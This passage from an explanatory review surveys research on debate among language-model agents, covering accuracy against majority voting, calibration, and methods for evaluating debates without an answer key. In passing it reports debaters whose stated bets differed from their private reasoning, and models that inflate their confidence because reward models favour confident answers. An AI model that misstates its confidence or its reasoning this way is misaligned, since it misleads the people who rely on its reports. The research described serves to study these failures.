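Liu and colleagues try to improve the private critique that they add to the counting model. When the conditions for neutral debate otherwise hold, the expected new belief is

p + δ/(S + C),

where p is the current belief, S is the total count so far and C is the number of counts that the exchange adds. The advantage of critique, δ, is the expected number of counts that the critique gives the right answer, minus the number it would give if it simply repeated the current belief.

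Suppose an agent starts with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, then adds one count for each of the five answers it reads and two for its critique. If on average 80% of the critique's counts go to the right answer, δ is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the expected belief rises by 0.4/12, from 0.600 to 0.633. If δ stays the same in later rounds, the next two gains shrink to 0.021 and 0.015 because the total count grows.

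To increase δ, Liu and colleagues train a model to choose between its own conflicting solutions. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program picks two of them. In one version, the program picks a solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both in random order and answers again. Training rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones in both stages.

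One experiment compared a single round of debate among five agents with a vote on their opening answers. Without debate training, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2% with the vote and 53.6% after debate on four sets of competition problems. With debate training, the averages were 56.7% and 61.6%, so debate added 4.9 points. This gain is better evidence for discussion than a comparison with an untrained model would be, because training improved the vote too.

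The average gives equal weight to tests of very different sizes. On the largest, with 500 problems, the trained model gained 0.2 points from debate. The large gains came from three competitions with 30 or 40 problems each. If every problem is weighted equally, the average gain from debate is a little over one point.

Debate also used twice as many responses as the vote. On the three smaller tests, debate with ten responses scored 88.0%, 37.9% and 32.2%, while a vote among 32 answers from the trained model scored 93.6%, 43.4% and 34.4%. Liu and colleagues did not report a vote among ten answers, which would show whether trained debate does better than voting with the same number of responses.

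### A theorem in favor of debate

Hu and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about debate than Choi and colleagues because their agents weigh each response as evidence for a hidden concept, while Choi and colleagues' agents only count answers.

Hu and colleagues assume that the right concept leads to the right answer more often than any wrong concept does, and that the question itself is evidence for the right concept. They also assume that agents respond independently given a concept, and that at least one opening response fits the right concept best. Choi and colleagues do not require such a response, and their model does not make a right answer more informative than a wrong one.

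From these premises, Hu and colleagues argue that average accuracy rises in every round, so debate ends up more accurate than a vote on the opening answers. The conclusion about voting does not follow, because their proof assumes that the opening vote is about as accurate as the average agent, apart from "minor discrepancies" that become negligible in large groups. This discrepancy is the whole benefit of voting, and it grows with the group. When agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question, the vote beats the average agent by about 8 points with five agents and 38 with 101. The proof also requires a response that strongly fits the right concept in every round, but the premises guarantee one only at the start.

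An agent that knew exactly how strong each response was as evidence would, on average, do at least as well as the majority vote, because it could count the votes itself and depart from the majority only when it had good reason to. Whether language models come close to such an agent is an empirical question.

Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds on tasks that mostly involved judging other models' responses. Debate beat a vote on the opening answers in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one, but most of the differences were within the reported margins of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six tasks. Its largest gain was from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which reply better follows an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% when judging whether statements about sports were plausible. If the theorem's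 conclusion applied to every model and task, losses that large should not occur.

Debate also made the outcomes more extreme. After two rounds on one of the judging benchmarks, usually either all seven agents were right or none were.

### Debating only when an agent is unsure

Debate can do little good, and some harm, on a question that an agent would have answered correctly alone. Yoa and colleagues therefore start with one agent, the leader, and measure its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer, instead of asking it to state its confidence. If the confidence is high enough, the answer stands. Otherwise the leader consults a critic, then a supporter and finally an expert, stopping as soon as its confidence is high enough.

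An answer's minimum token probability helps predict whether it is right. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, answers with a minimum of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, and those below 0.50 were right 50.9% of the time.

Yoa and colleagues prove that selective debate improves on the leader's accuracy by at least the product of three quantities: the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, the chance that a consulted peer then gives a good response, and the improvement from such a response. With values of 30%, 50% and 20 points, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof assumes that good responses help and that other responses do no harm, so most of the conclusion is already in the premises. It also compares the method with a single agent, not with a vote. They show separately that consulting one peer at a time falls outside the conditions for neutral debate, but belief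 could then drift either toward the right answer or away from it.

Yoa and colleagues' experiments include a vote among seven answers. On the 500 problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 74.8% with ordinary debate, 86.4% with the vote and 87.2% with selective debate. Selective debate used about 1,100 tokens per question, while the vote used 5,200. When they ran selective debate five times and took a vote, accuracy rose to 88.0%. That run used roughly as many tokens as the seven-answer vote and got eight more problems right.

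The savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. With GPT-4.1-mini, selective debate was only 0.4 points more accurate than the vote on the same problems. That model alone scored 73.0% on this mixed set but 79.8% on a set of only the hardest problems, which suggests that the scoring program missed some right answers on the mixed set.

### Pairing different models

A second model may contribute information that copies of the first lack. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, AAMAS, May 2026) paired Qwen3-32B with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason at length before answering. The models worked on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, such as whether a student who drank coffee before a test would have scored lower without it. Some questions used nonsense words so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge of the world.

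One model, picked at random, answered first. The other looked for flaws in the answer, and if the two agreed, the debate ended. If they disagreed, the first model could defend its answer or change it, and the second could reply once more. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 78.0% before debate to 87.5% after it, and Qwen's from 84.2% to 89.4%. On questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, DeepSeek improved from 67.9% to 80.0% and Qwen from 71.5% to 80.4%.

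These gains are much too large to come from neutral drift, and the weaker model helped the stronger one. When two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so every disagreement includes the good response that Hu and colleagues' theorem requires.

The main comparison was between accuracy before and after debate, not between debate and a majority vote. When two agents disagree, their vote is always a tie, and breaking ties by coin toss would give the average of their separate scores, about 81%, which debate clearly beat. But debate also gave the models a second look at the question, so a stricter test would compare it with taking several independent answers from each model and letting each model check its own work.

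Vamosi and Forkert used no judge, partly because earlier work had found that judges tend to favor the last speaker. This bias could in principle favor the right answer if the agent with that answer always spoke last, but this arrangement, like the oracle, requires knowing which agent is right.

### Which methods work without an answer key?

All these experiments used an answer key for scoring. The table shows which methods also need one to operate and how each compared with a majority vote.

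| Method | Result against a vote | Other use of the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Higher on average, lower in arithmetic | During debate |
| Conformist and Follower | Lower on average | None |
| Diverse starts | Mixed | None |
| Confidence weighting | Usually slightly higher | In training |
| Trained critique | Higher, with fewer answers in the vote | In training |
| Debate among judges (Hu and colleagues) | Higher in 15 of 22 comparisons | To decide when to stop, in one version |
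| Selective debate | Equal or slightly higher in mathematics | None |
| Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1 | Not the main comparison | None |

Hu and colleagues' rule ends debate once the distribution of the number of right agents per question stabilizes. A version for unscored questions would have to track agreement between agents, who can settle on a wrong answer.

A method that needs no answer key can still be unjustified on a contested question. Suppose agents discuss whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations. The Conformist rule would make the most common opinion harder to change, even though agreement among copies of one model is little reason to believe that opinion. Selective debate could fail similarly if the leader had learned to give a one-sided answer fluently, because its token probabilities would be high and it would never consult a critic.

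Starting a debate from diverse answers is easier to justify, because an objection can defeat an argument only if some agent raises it. Someone would still have to decide when two answers count as different, and agents that fail to recognize a right answer to an exam question may also overlook a good objection. Pairing different models could also bring in objections, but when models disagree about ethics, there may not be exactly one right side.

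The methods that rely on training face a different difficulty, because a program that can reward a model for high confidence in a correct sum has no comparable way to score 80% confidence in a moral judgment. Trained critique may transfer better, since an agent that has learned to find false steps in proofs might also notice them in ethical arguments. But Liu and colleagues trained and tested it on mathematics, where a program could check whether the critique had led to the right answer.

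## Do debaters become better calibrated or only more confident?

In Prasad and Nguyen's policy debates, the models' bets on their own chance of winning were on average too high at the start and even higher at the end. Confidence also tends to rise in experiments where agents can change their answers. Accuracy rises too in some of these experiments, but in others confidence rises most when the group is wrong.

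### The betting experiment

The ten models debated six policy motions in pairs, on assigned sides, with three speeches each. Opponents wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's current speech. After every speech, each debater bet between 0 and 100 on its own chance of winning.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. The table gives the mean bets, in percent, for the three conditions with private bets.

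| Debaters | First bet | Last bet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 10.4 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Copies told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 |

Telling copies of the same model the odds removed all of their initial overconfidence but only about a third of the later rise in confidence. The debaters may just have repeated the number in the prompt at first and then moved away from it.

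In the fourth condition, copies could see each other's bets. This was meant to test whether making bets public changes behavior, but according to the prompt in the paper's appendix, the debaters were also told that their chance of winning was 50%. If they behaved differently from copies that bet privately and weren't told the odds, either change could be the cause.

### Why two opposing bets should add up to 100

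The two sides' chances of winning a debate add up to 100%, so the bets of well-calibrated debaters must average 50% over many debates, even when one side is stronger. When different models debated each other, their first bets averaged 22.9 points above 50%, and their last bets 33.3 points above.

A single debate is weaker evidence, because debaters can have different information. Suppose each speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong speech always beats a weak one, and a coin toss decides between equals. A debater that has information only about its own speech has a 75% chance of winning if that speech is strong and a 25% chance if it is weak. When both speeches are strong, both debaters can therefore reasonably bet 75. When both are weak, both will bet 25, so the average over many debates is still 50%.

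Private information cannot explain the actual bets. In 37 of the 60 debates between different models (61.7%), both sides ended with bets above 75%. Only one side can win a debate, so only 37 of those 74 high bets could win. Even if only the winner had bet above 75% in each of the other 23 debates, 60 of the 97 high bets would have won, or 62%. If the debaters had been well calibrated, more than 75% would have won. Among the copies that were told their chance was 50%, no debate ended with both sides above 75%.

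This argument would hold even if the verdicts were unfair, but identifying which debaters were overconfident depends on the verdicts. Prasad and Nguyen used a jury of AI models, which was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates and gave 71.7% of the wins to the side opposing the motion. A debater could have been well calibrated overall by always betting 72% when opposing and 28% when proposing, without assessing the arguments. The many split juries suggest either that most debates were close or that the jurors had different standards. Neither explanation would justify an average bet of 83%, but both make the jury a doubtful measure of any one debater's calibration.

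### What were the debaters predicting?

The bets were clearly too high, but they were predictions of winning, not judgments about the motion. The assigned side may have affected them, because a model prompted to argue for a motion may stay in that role when it reports its chance of winning. To separate the role from the belief, researchers would have to measure the belief first. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) does this for subjective questions. Its models stated their views before the debate and chose which position to defend, facing a judge whose persona conflicted with those views. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, so a debater assigned to a side it rejects has some reason to bet lower. The policy debates could have tested whether it does.

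Timing could have raised the bets as well. When a debater places its last bet, it has read all three of its own speeches but only two of its opponent's, so it has just answered the opponent's points without seeing the opponent's reply. A well-calibrated debater would allow for the missing speech, so even if the timing explains the rise, it doesn't justify it. Asking for another bet after both sides had read every speech would show how much of the rise remains.

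The betting rules may not have rewarded honest probabilities either. Suppose a debater wins its stake if it wins the debate and loses the stake otherwise. With a 60% chance of winning, it gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per point staked, so it does best by betting the maximum of 100. The logarithmic reward that Zhu and colleagues used to train their agents avoids this problem. Prasad and Nguyen also found debaters that chose their bets for strategic reasons, and others whose private reasoning implied a different level of confidence from their bets. Some of the bets are therefore poor evidence of what the model would have said if asked directly for its chance of winning.

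Asking debaters to look critically at their own case worked fairly well, reducing the average rise in confidence to 3.05 points. Perhaps they had not previously considered how they might lose. But a prompt that raises the possibility of losing also implies that they should report a lower number, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### How can confidence rise while accuracy stays flat?

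Choi and colleagues' counting model predicts that an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same during debate. This is compatible with the betting results. Choi and colleagues measured how often agents that could change their answers were right, while the bettors had to keep their assigned sides and estimated their own chances of winning.

Even within one debate, confidence can rise while accuracy stays flat. In the earlier example, five agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question and copy one another's answers at random until they all agree. If an agent's stated confidence is the share of the group, itself included, that gives the same answer, confidence averages 62% at the start, which is close to the agents' accuracy. At the end it is 100%, but the agents are still right only 60% of the time. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached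 it independently, but they reached it by copying.

Agreement cannot explain the rise in confidence in the betting experiment, because the two sides never agreed. If a debate with fixed sides reveals who is stronger, one debater should become more confident and the other less, so their average bet should stay at 50%. A rise in that average is therefore harder to justify between opponents than among agents who are converging on one answer.

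### Confidence when agents can change their answers

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest parallel to the betting experiment in cooperative debate. Open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters discussed questions on medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects, all of which had an answer key. Agents gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer and saw one another's scores. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 5.5 points in debates that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one.

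Final confidence averaged 93.1% in debates that ended with the right answer and 89.3% in those that ended with a wrong one. Subtracting the rises gives starting levels of about 87.6% and 78.9%. The gap between the two groups shrank from almost nine points to less than four, so the agents' confidence was a better guide to the outcome before the discussion than after it. Confidence near 90% was also far too high, since only 46.4% of the debates that lasted more than one round ended with the right answer.

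Agents that changed their answer also became more confident, by 10.6 points in the debates that ended right and 7.4 in those that ended wrong. This difference is in the right direction, but agents that moved to a wrong answer still usually reported higher confidence. Pitre and colleagues did not report what happens to confidence when agents reconsider alone, so part of the rise may come from answering a second time rather than from anything the other agents wrote.

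The paired reasoning models of Vamosi and Forkert behaved similarly when they debated questions about cause and effect. Their confidence never fell below 60%. It did not drop when a model defended its answer against criticism, and it usually rose considerably when a model accepted its opponent's answer. But accuracy also improved, so part of the increase in confidence was justified. High stated confidence evidently did not prevent these models from changing their minds, since in 577 cases the first speaker gave a wrong answer with over 90% confidence and changed to the right one during the debate.

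Whether debate makes confidence more informative also depends on the task. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio tested this in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) with 30 combinations of model pair and task, using open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The two models in each pair answered alone, exchanged their reasoning once and answered again. The researchers measured confidence both from the token probabilities of each response and from the scores the models reported.

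They then discarded the least confident answers, a few at a time, and tracked the accuracy of the rest. If two of four answers are right, and those two have the highest confidence, discarding the other two raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Accuracy stays at about 50% if confidence is unrelated to correctness. AUARC is the average accuracy over all these cuts. The table shows the change in AUARC after debate, in percentage points, compared with the better single model. The last column gives the change in F1, here a measure of accuracy that accounts for every answer category.

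| Task | AUARC, token probability | AUARC, stated confidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College exam questions (MMLU) | +7.6 | +8.4 | +4.4 |
| Detecting hate speech | +0.9 | −8.4 | −3.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | −1.6 | −1.5 | −4.8 |
| Detecting an author's stance (VAST) | −0.9 | −2.2 | −6.0 |
| Detecting an author's stance (EZStance) | −5.3 | −5.1 | −8.2 |

AUARC rises when accuracy rises, even if confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so changes in accuracy must explain some of the gain on exam questions and some of the losses elsewhere. But AUARC rose by more than F1 did on the exam questions, which suggests that confidence itself became more useful. A separate measure of how closely confidence scores matched outcomes also improved on those questions.

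Debate lowered accuracy on both stance tasks, and confidence became a worse guide to which answers to trust. These tasks are more open to interpretation than the others. To decide whether an author supports a proposal, a model may have to judge irony or infer an unstated opinion, and two careful people could disagree. The stance tasks have answer keys, but they resemble contested questions more than exam questions do.

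Results were much better when the two models debated only the questions they disagreed on. AUARC then improved on all five tasks under both measures of confidence, by 0.9 to 7.1 points. When two models already agree, debate can lead them to abandon a right answer and is unlikely to lead them to a better one. It may also make them more confident without adding any evidence.

When a task has no answer key, researchers can measure a rise in confidence but cannot tell whether it is justified. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) had several models discuss how to label texts, and measured confidence by counting expressions of certainty and subtracting expressions of doubt. Every model's confidence rose over the rounds, and the models' wording became more alike. They may have found good reasons for their labels or picked up one another's tone.

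Confidence after a discussion still helps predict which answers are correct. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), accuracy was 74.2% at the lowest level of confidence and 90.2% at the highest. This only compares answers with each other, so it doesn't rule out an unjustified rise in confidence across all of them. If every agent added ten points to its confidence score in each round, the most confident answers would still be the most accurate, but the scores would soon be far too high.

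The ten models in the betting experiment date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and most of the cooperative experiments used small or medium-sized open models. It is an open question how the leading models of late 2026 would bet.

### How training from human feedback raises stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces overconfidence to a training stage that most chatbots go through. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

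The researchers asked two language models common-sense questions before and after this stage and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The scores were spread fairly widely before it but clustered near the top afterward, whether or not the answers were right.

To find the reason, Leng and colleagues added random confidence scores to existing responses. They had the reward model compare two copies of the same response, one with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward model consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response. A language model trained with such a reward model can therefore earn a higher reward just by stating high confidence.

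This helps explain why debaters start out too confident. It explains the rise during a debate less well, because the experiments covered single answers with no discussion. The bettors who knew that their chance was 50% started at 50.0%, so their training did not force them to state a high number, but their bets still rose afterward.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces overconfidence to a small group of components inside the models, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most important ones made stated confidence considerably more accurate. Fact recall uses a longer path of components that starts in earlier layers. If the two processes are partly separate, a model's stated confidence could rise during a debate without any change in how often it answers correctly. All the models tested had already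 been through instruction training, so the experiment does not establish that training created the mechanism.

### Methods for calibrating debaters

A simple remedy is to correct the scores before other agents see them. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had two different models debate and share confidence scores, taken either from token probabilities or from the models' own statements. Lin and Hooi first collected scores on separate questions with known answers and fitted a curve that maps each score to the percentage of answers with that score that were right. If answers with a score of 95 were right 70% of the time, the other debater would see 70.

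In debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on the MMLU exam, the final answer was right 78.3% of the time without confidence scores and 83.3% with corrected token-based scores. Part of this gain may come from how the pair settled disagreements, since the more confident agent's answer replaced a coin toss when scores were available. But the agents' own answers improved too. Llama scored 82.0% alone, 76.7% after a debate without scores and 83.4% after a debate with them. The scores seem to have helped it resist a weaker partner, although the final answer was only slightly better than Llama's without any debate.

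Lin and Hooi fitted their correction to answers from before the discussion and then used it in every round. If confidence rises during a debate for no good reason, the corrected scores will be too high in later rounds. For example, an agent might give a wrong answer a score of 80 at first and 95 after some discussion. The correction would treat that 95 like an opening score of 95, although answers scored 95 after discussion may be right much less often. Fitting a separate correction for each round would be safer. Zhu and colleagues raise a different objection, that accurate scores do not help unless agents know how much weight to give them.

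Another problem is how to combine the confidence of several agents into one figure for the group. Suppose two agents give the same answer to a yes-or-no question and each has an 80% chance of being right. If their evidence is independent, the chance that the shared answer is right is

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%.

Two agents do not have independent evidence if they have read each other's reasoning or learned from similar data. Elahi and colleagues therefore convert the combined figure to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of being right, and multiply it by a discount. They estimated the discount from questions with known answers. It was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65, which lowers the 94% in the example to 86%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.0 to 5.5 points for token probabilities and from 11.2 to 6.3 for stated confidence.

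Under their full method, an agent also keeps its original answer unless debate raises its confidence by more than a threshold, again estimated from questions with known answers. Across the 30 settings, the group's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones significantly better than a single agent's confidence or the confidence after either kind of ordinary debate. Accuracy stayed close to that of the better single model on the stance tasks, where unrestricted debate had lowered it by six to eight points.

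Token probabilities avoid the bias in models' own reports of their confidence, but how well they signal mistakes can depend on an agent's role. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one copy of GPT-4o-mini argue for a score for a student essay and another criticize the argument. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged the reasoning of both and flagged serious failures such as invented evidence. The researchers then compared pairs of responses, one with a serious failure and one without. Token confidence was lower for the failure in 80% of pairs from the agent arguing for the score, but in only 63% of pairs from the critic. Guessing would give 50%. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the best. The weaker result for critics matters because debate relies on criticism to expose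 mistakes.

Most of these corrections rely on questions with known answers. Leng and colleagues offer two that do not. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r + 2(r − m)(s − ½),

where r is the reward model's score for the response with the confidence statement removed, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores 0.5 above average earns an extra 0.4 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.4 if it states 10%. For a response 0.5 below average, the signs are reversed. Both methods made confidence more accurate than ordinary feedback training did on six sets of questions, with similar or better accuracy. With Llama3-8B on grade-school word problems, the retrained reward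 model cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 points.

A developer could apply either method to a question such as whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations, because both methods need only people's preferences between responses. The model would then learn to be confident in the kind of answer its raters prefer. Raters tend to prefer the right answer on word problems, but two groups with opposite views on a moral question could train two models to be equally confident in opposite conclusions.

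## How can debate be judged when there is no ground truth?

Suppose five agents discuss whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations. Four approve because a study found the technique safe. The fifth objects that the scientists who ran the study have since withdrawn it. The four repeat their case more fluently and at greater length, and the fifth gives in. The group is now unanimous, eloquent and confident, but it has dropped the best objection anyone raised, and without an answer key, no one could detect this from the result alone.

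Agreement is an especially poor signal because it depends so much on the prompt. In the debates on opinion questions in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement when agents were told to seek common ground, compared with 10% to 19% when they were told to stress-test one another's positions. Yet agents ended with their first choice in at least 92% of cases, whichever models took part, so the amount of agreement mostly reflected the requested tone.

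Several other tests are available. None replaces an answer key, but each can detect some kinds of bad debate.

### Can the next change of mind be predicted?

A coherent reasoner cannot tell in advance which way it will change its mind, which is the rational-belief sense of "martingale". He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this principle into a test. Over many questions, an agent's opening belief should therefore be no help in predicting how it will revise that belief. He and colleagues fit a straight line to the data:

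change in belief = β₀ + M × opening belief.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a pattern He and colleagues call entrenchment.

For example, suppose an agent starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in "yes" on four questions, and ends with 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. The change rises by 0.02 for each 0.1 increase in opening belief, so M is 0.2. Someone who knew this pattern could have predicted each change from the opening belief, without reading the arguments.

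He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, each with three system prompts. The models forecast events, considered opinions from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves that held the opposite position. The table averages the 18 scores for each combination of task and method and counts those that were significantly above zero.

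| Domain | Step by step, mean | Above zero | Debate, mean | Above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | 15 of 18 | −0.01 | 0 of 18 |
| Forum opinions | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 11 of 18 |

He et al. conclude from a pooled analysis that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting results support this, but in paper review the average entrenchment score was more than twice as high with debate as without it. On forum opinions, debate produced few significant scores, partly because its estimates were noisier. For example, DeepSeek R1's score of 0.096 in debate was not significant, while its score of 0.050 in step-by-step reasoning was.

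GPT-4o read each transcript as an independent observer and estimated the probability of "yes" after each step. In the debates, the score therefore measures changes in GPT-4o's estimates rather than in the beliefs of the debaters, who were assigned sides. Two people each repeated the task on about 20 problems, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

Agents can easily score zero for bad reasons. If every belief rises by 0.1 whatever its starting point, the slope is zero, even though the change is completely predictable. An agent that never changes its mind also scores zero. The agents in Choi and colleagues' counting model, which ignore all reasons and only tally answers, score zero on average too.

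A positive score can also be harmless. Suppose an agent is too cautious and gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6, although that answer is right 90% of the time. If discussion moves its probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.7 on some questions and from 0.4 to 0.3 on others, M is 1, far above anything in the table, but the agent's probabilities have become more accurate. The test assumes that opening beliefs are well calibrated, which nobody can check on a contested question.

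### Does the conclusion survive a change of setup?

A conclusion that rests on reasons should not depend on who spoke first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested the effect of speaking order in teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, which spoke in turn. Among questions where the two sides had disagreed beforehand and one side's answer won, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% and 66.4%, respectively. Although these questions had answer keys, the shift in influence can be measured without them.

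Speaking second can be an advantage in a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had models argue about 145 subjective questions before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favored the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. No fixed correction for speaking order will therefore work in every case, so researchers have to run each debate in both orders.

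The debate format can also affect whether a researcher would call a model stubborn or compliant. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1 discuss everyday moral dilemmas with one other model at a time. When both answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas. When they took turns, it tended to adopt verdicts that others had already given.

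Some effects of speaking order fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. Early in the debate, attitudes leaned toward whichever partisan had spoken first, but by the concluding remarks they tended to be the same whatever the order. Stability tests should therefore compare final positions.

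Evaluations of debate also have to allow for models that change their verdicts at random. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how consistently each model decides the same legal dispute when it sees no arguments, and uses this as a baseline for the effect of reversing the order of the parties. Reversing the order changed verdicts more than random variation did.

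In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four AI judges chose the better of two responses, with a reference answer for each pair. Stable verdicts, which stayed the same when the two responses swapped places, were right 60% to 69% of the time. Verdicts that flipped were right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. A flip is therefore a good reason to discard a verdict, but 31% to 40% of the stable verdicts were also wrong.

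A verdict can be stable because the judge already favored one position before the debate. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues varied which model defended each position. On a given question, the judge chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever model defended it. They suspect that this was largely due to the judge's prior opinion. Asking the judge for its opinion before it reads anything would test this.

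Replacing the judge can expose such a prejudice. In later experiments, Carro, Mester and colleagues had several models judge debates about little-known technologies (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. Testing only one of these judges would have given a misleading picture of debate. But a second AI judge may share the faults of the first, in which case both could agree on a bad verdict. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that models' assessments of arguments got worse as the arguments got longer and varied with the arguments' position in the debate.

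### Measuring the discussion itself

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) scores how agents reach a conclusion. In each round, every agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a separate model rates that agent's reasoning from 0 to 1. The study calculates four main measures from these numbers.

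| Measure | Calculation | Fault it is meant to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Average change of position per round, multiplied by the reasoning score | Agents never move, or move without good reasons |
| Responsiveness | How often agents move closer to the others' previous average, allowing for reasoning quality | Agents ignore one another |
| Influence asymmetry | How unevenly agents share influence, from 0 to 1 | One agent dominates |
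| Balance | Low if agreement comes in one jump, or if disagreement keeps rising and falling | Agreement is premature or erratic |

For example, an agent that moves from 2 to 1 with a reasoning score of 0.8 contributes 0.8 to engagement. For influence, the researchers count how often others move toward an agent's previous position, again weighted by reasoning. If p is each agent's share of the total and A is the number of agents, then

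asymmetry = 1 + (Σ p log p)/log A.

Three agents with equal shares score 0. If one has 80% of the influence and the others 10% each, the score is 0.42.

To check the measures, Pitre and colleagues introduced faults into some debates. Engagement fell by 81% when they told agents not to change position, and responsiveness fell by 79% when agents ignored one another. Each fault mainly affected the measure designed to detect it.

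People then judged which of two debates on city planning or politics showed better deliberation. The average of the four measures matched their choice 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for an AI judge and 51% to 57% for whether the agents had reached consensus. The comparison is partly circular, because people were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence. There were also only 60 pairs of debates for each subject.

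The results on exam questions are stronger evidence, because the answer key was independent of the measures. When most agents started out wrong, debates with high process scores recovered the right answer 74% of the time, and those with low scores 40% of the time. Some of this difference may arise because easier questions produce both better discussions and more recoveries. On several measures, accuracy levelled off or fell at very high scores, so more movement and responsiveness are not always better.

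Responsiveness and balance can both be misleading. Responsiveness counts only movement toward the group. Suppose an agent at 0 faces two peers at 2 and notices that both rely on the same guess. The agent has found an undercutting defeater, but it gets no credit for responding to its peers if it moves to −1, whereas it would if it gave in and moved to 1. Balance is highest when nobody moves during the debate, even though engagement and responsiveness are both zero.

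Pitre and colleagues also measured whether agents would prefer a different final position and whether they ended up more satisfied. Copies of one model did better than mixed groups on both measures (0.94 against 0.78, and 0.56 against 0.35) but scored lower for balance. Judging debates by the agents' satisfaction with the outcome would therefore favor groups that have little to disagree about.

Measures based only on a model's position can miss a change in its reasons for that position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qwen3.8-27B hardly ever became less likely to choose its option after a peer objected. But in 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating of its own earlier statement dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". On a defeasible question, holding a conclusion more tentatively may be the right response to an objection.

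### What can human judges add?

People can bring knowledge and experience that the models lack, and researchers can ask their opinions before the debate. In the 2026 experiments of Carro and colleagues, with 507 people in all, participants chose between two statements about a technology, then read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who instead talked to a single AI adviser arguing for one answer.

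Participants started out below chance, so more than half of the improvement only brought them up to the 50% they could have expected from tossing a coin. Carro and colleagues also tested people on a related question that they had not seen debated. Accuracy on that question was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

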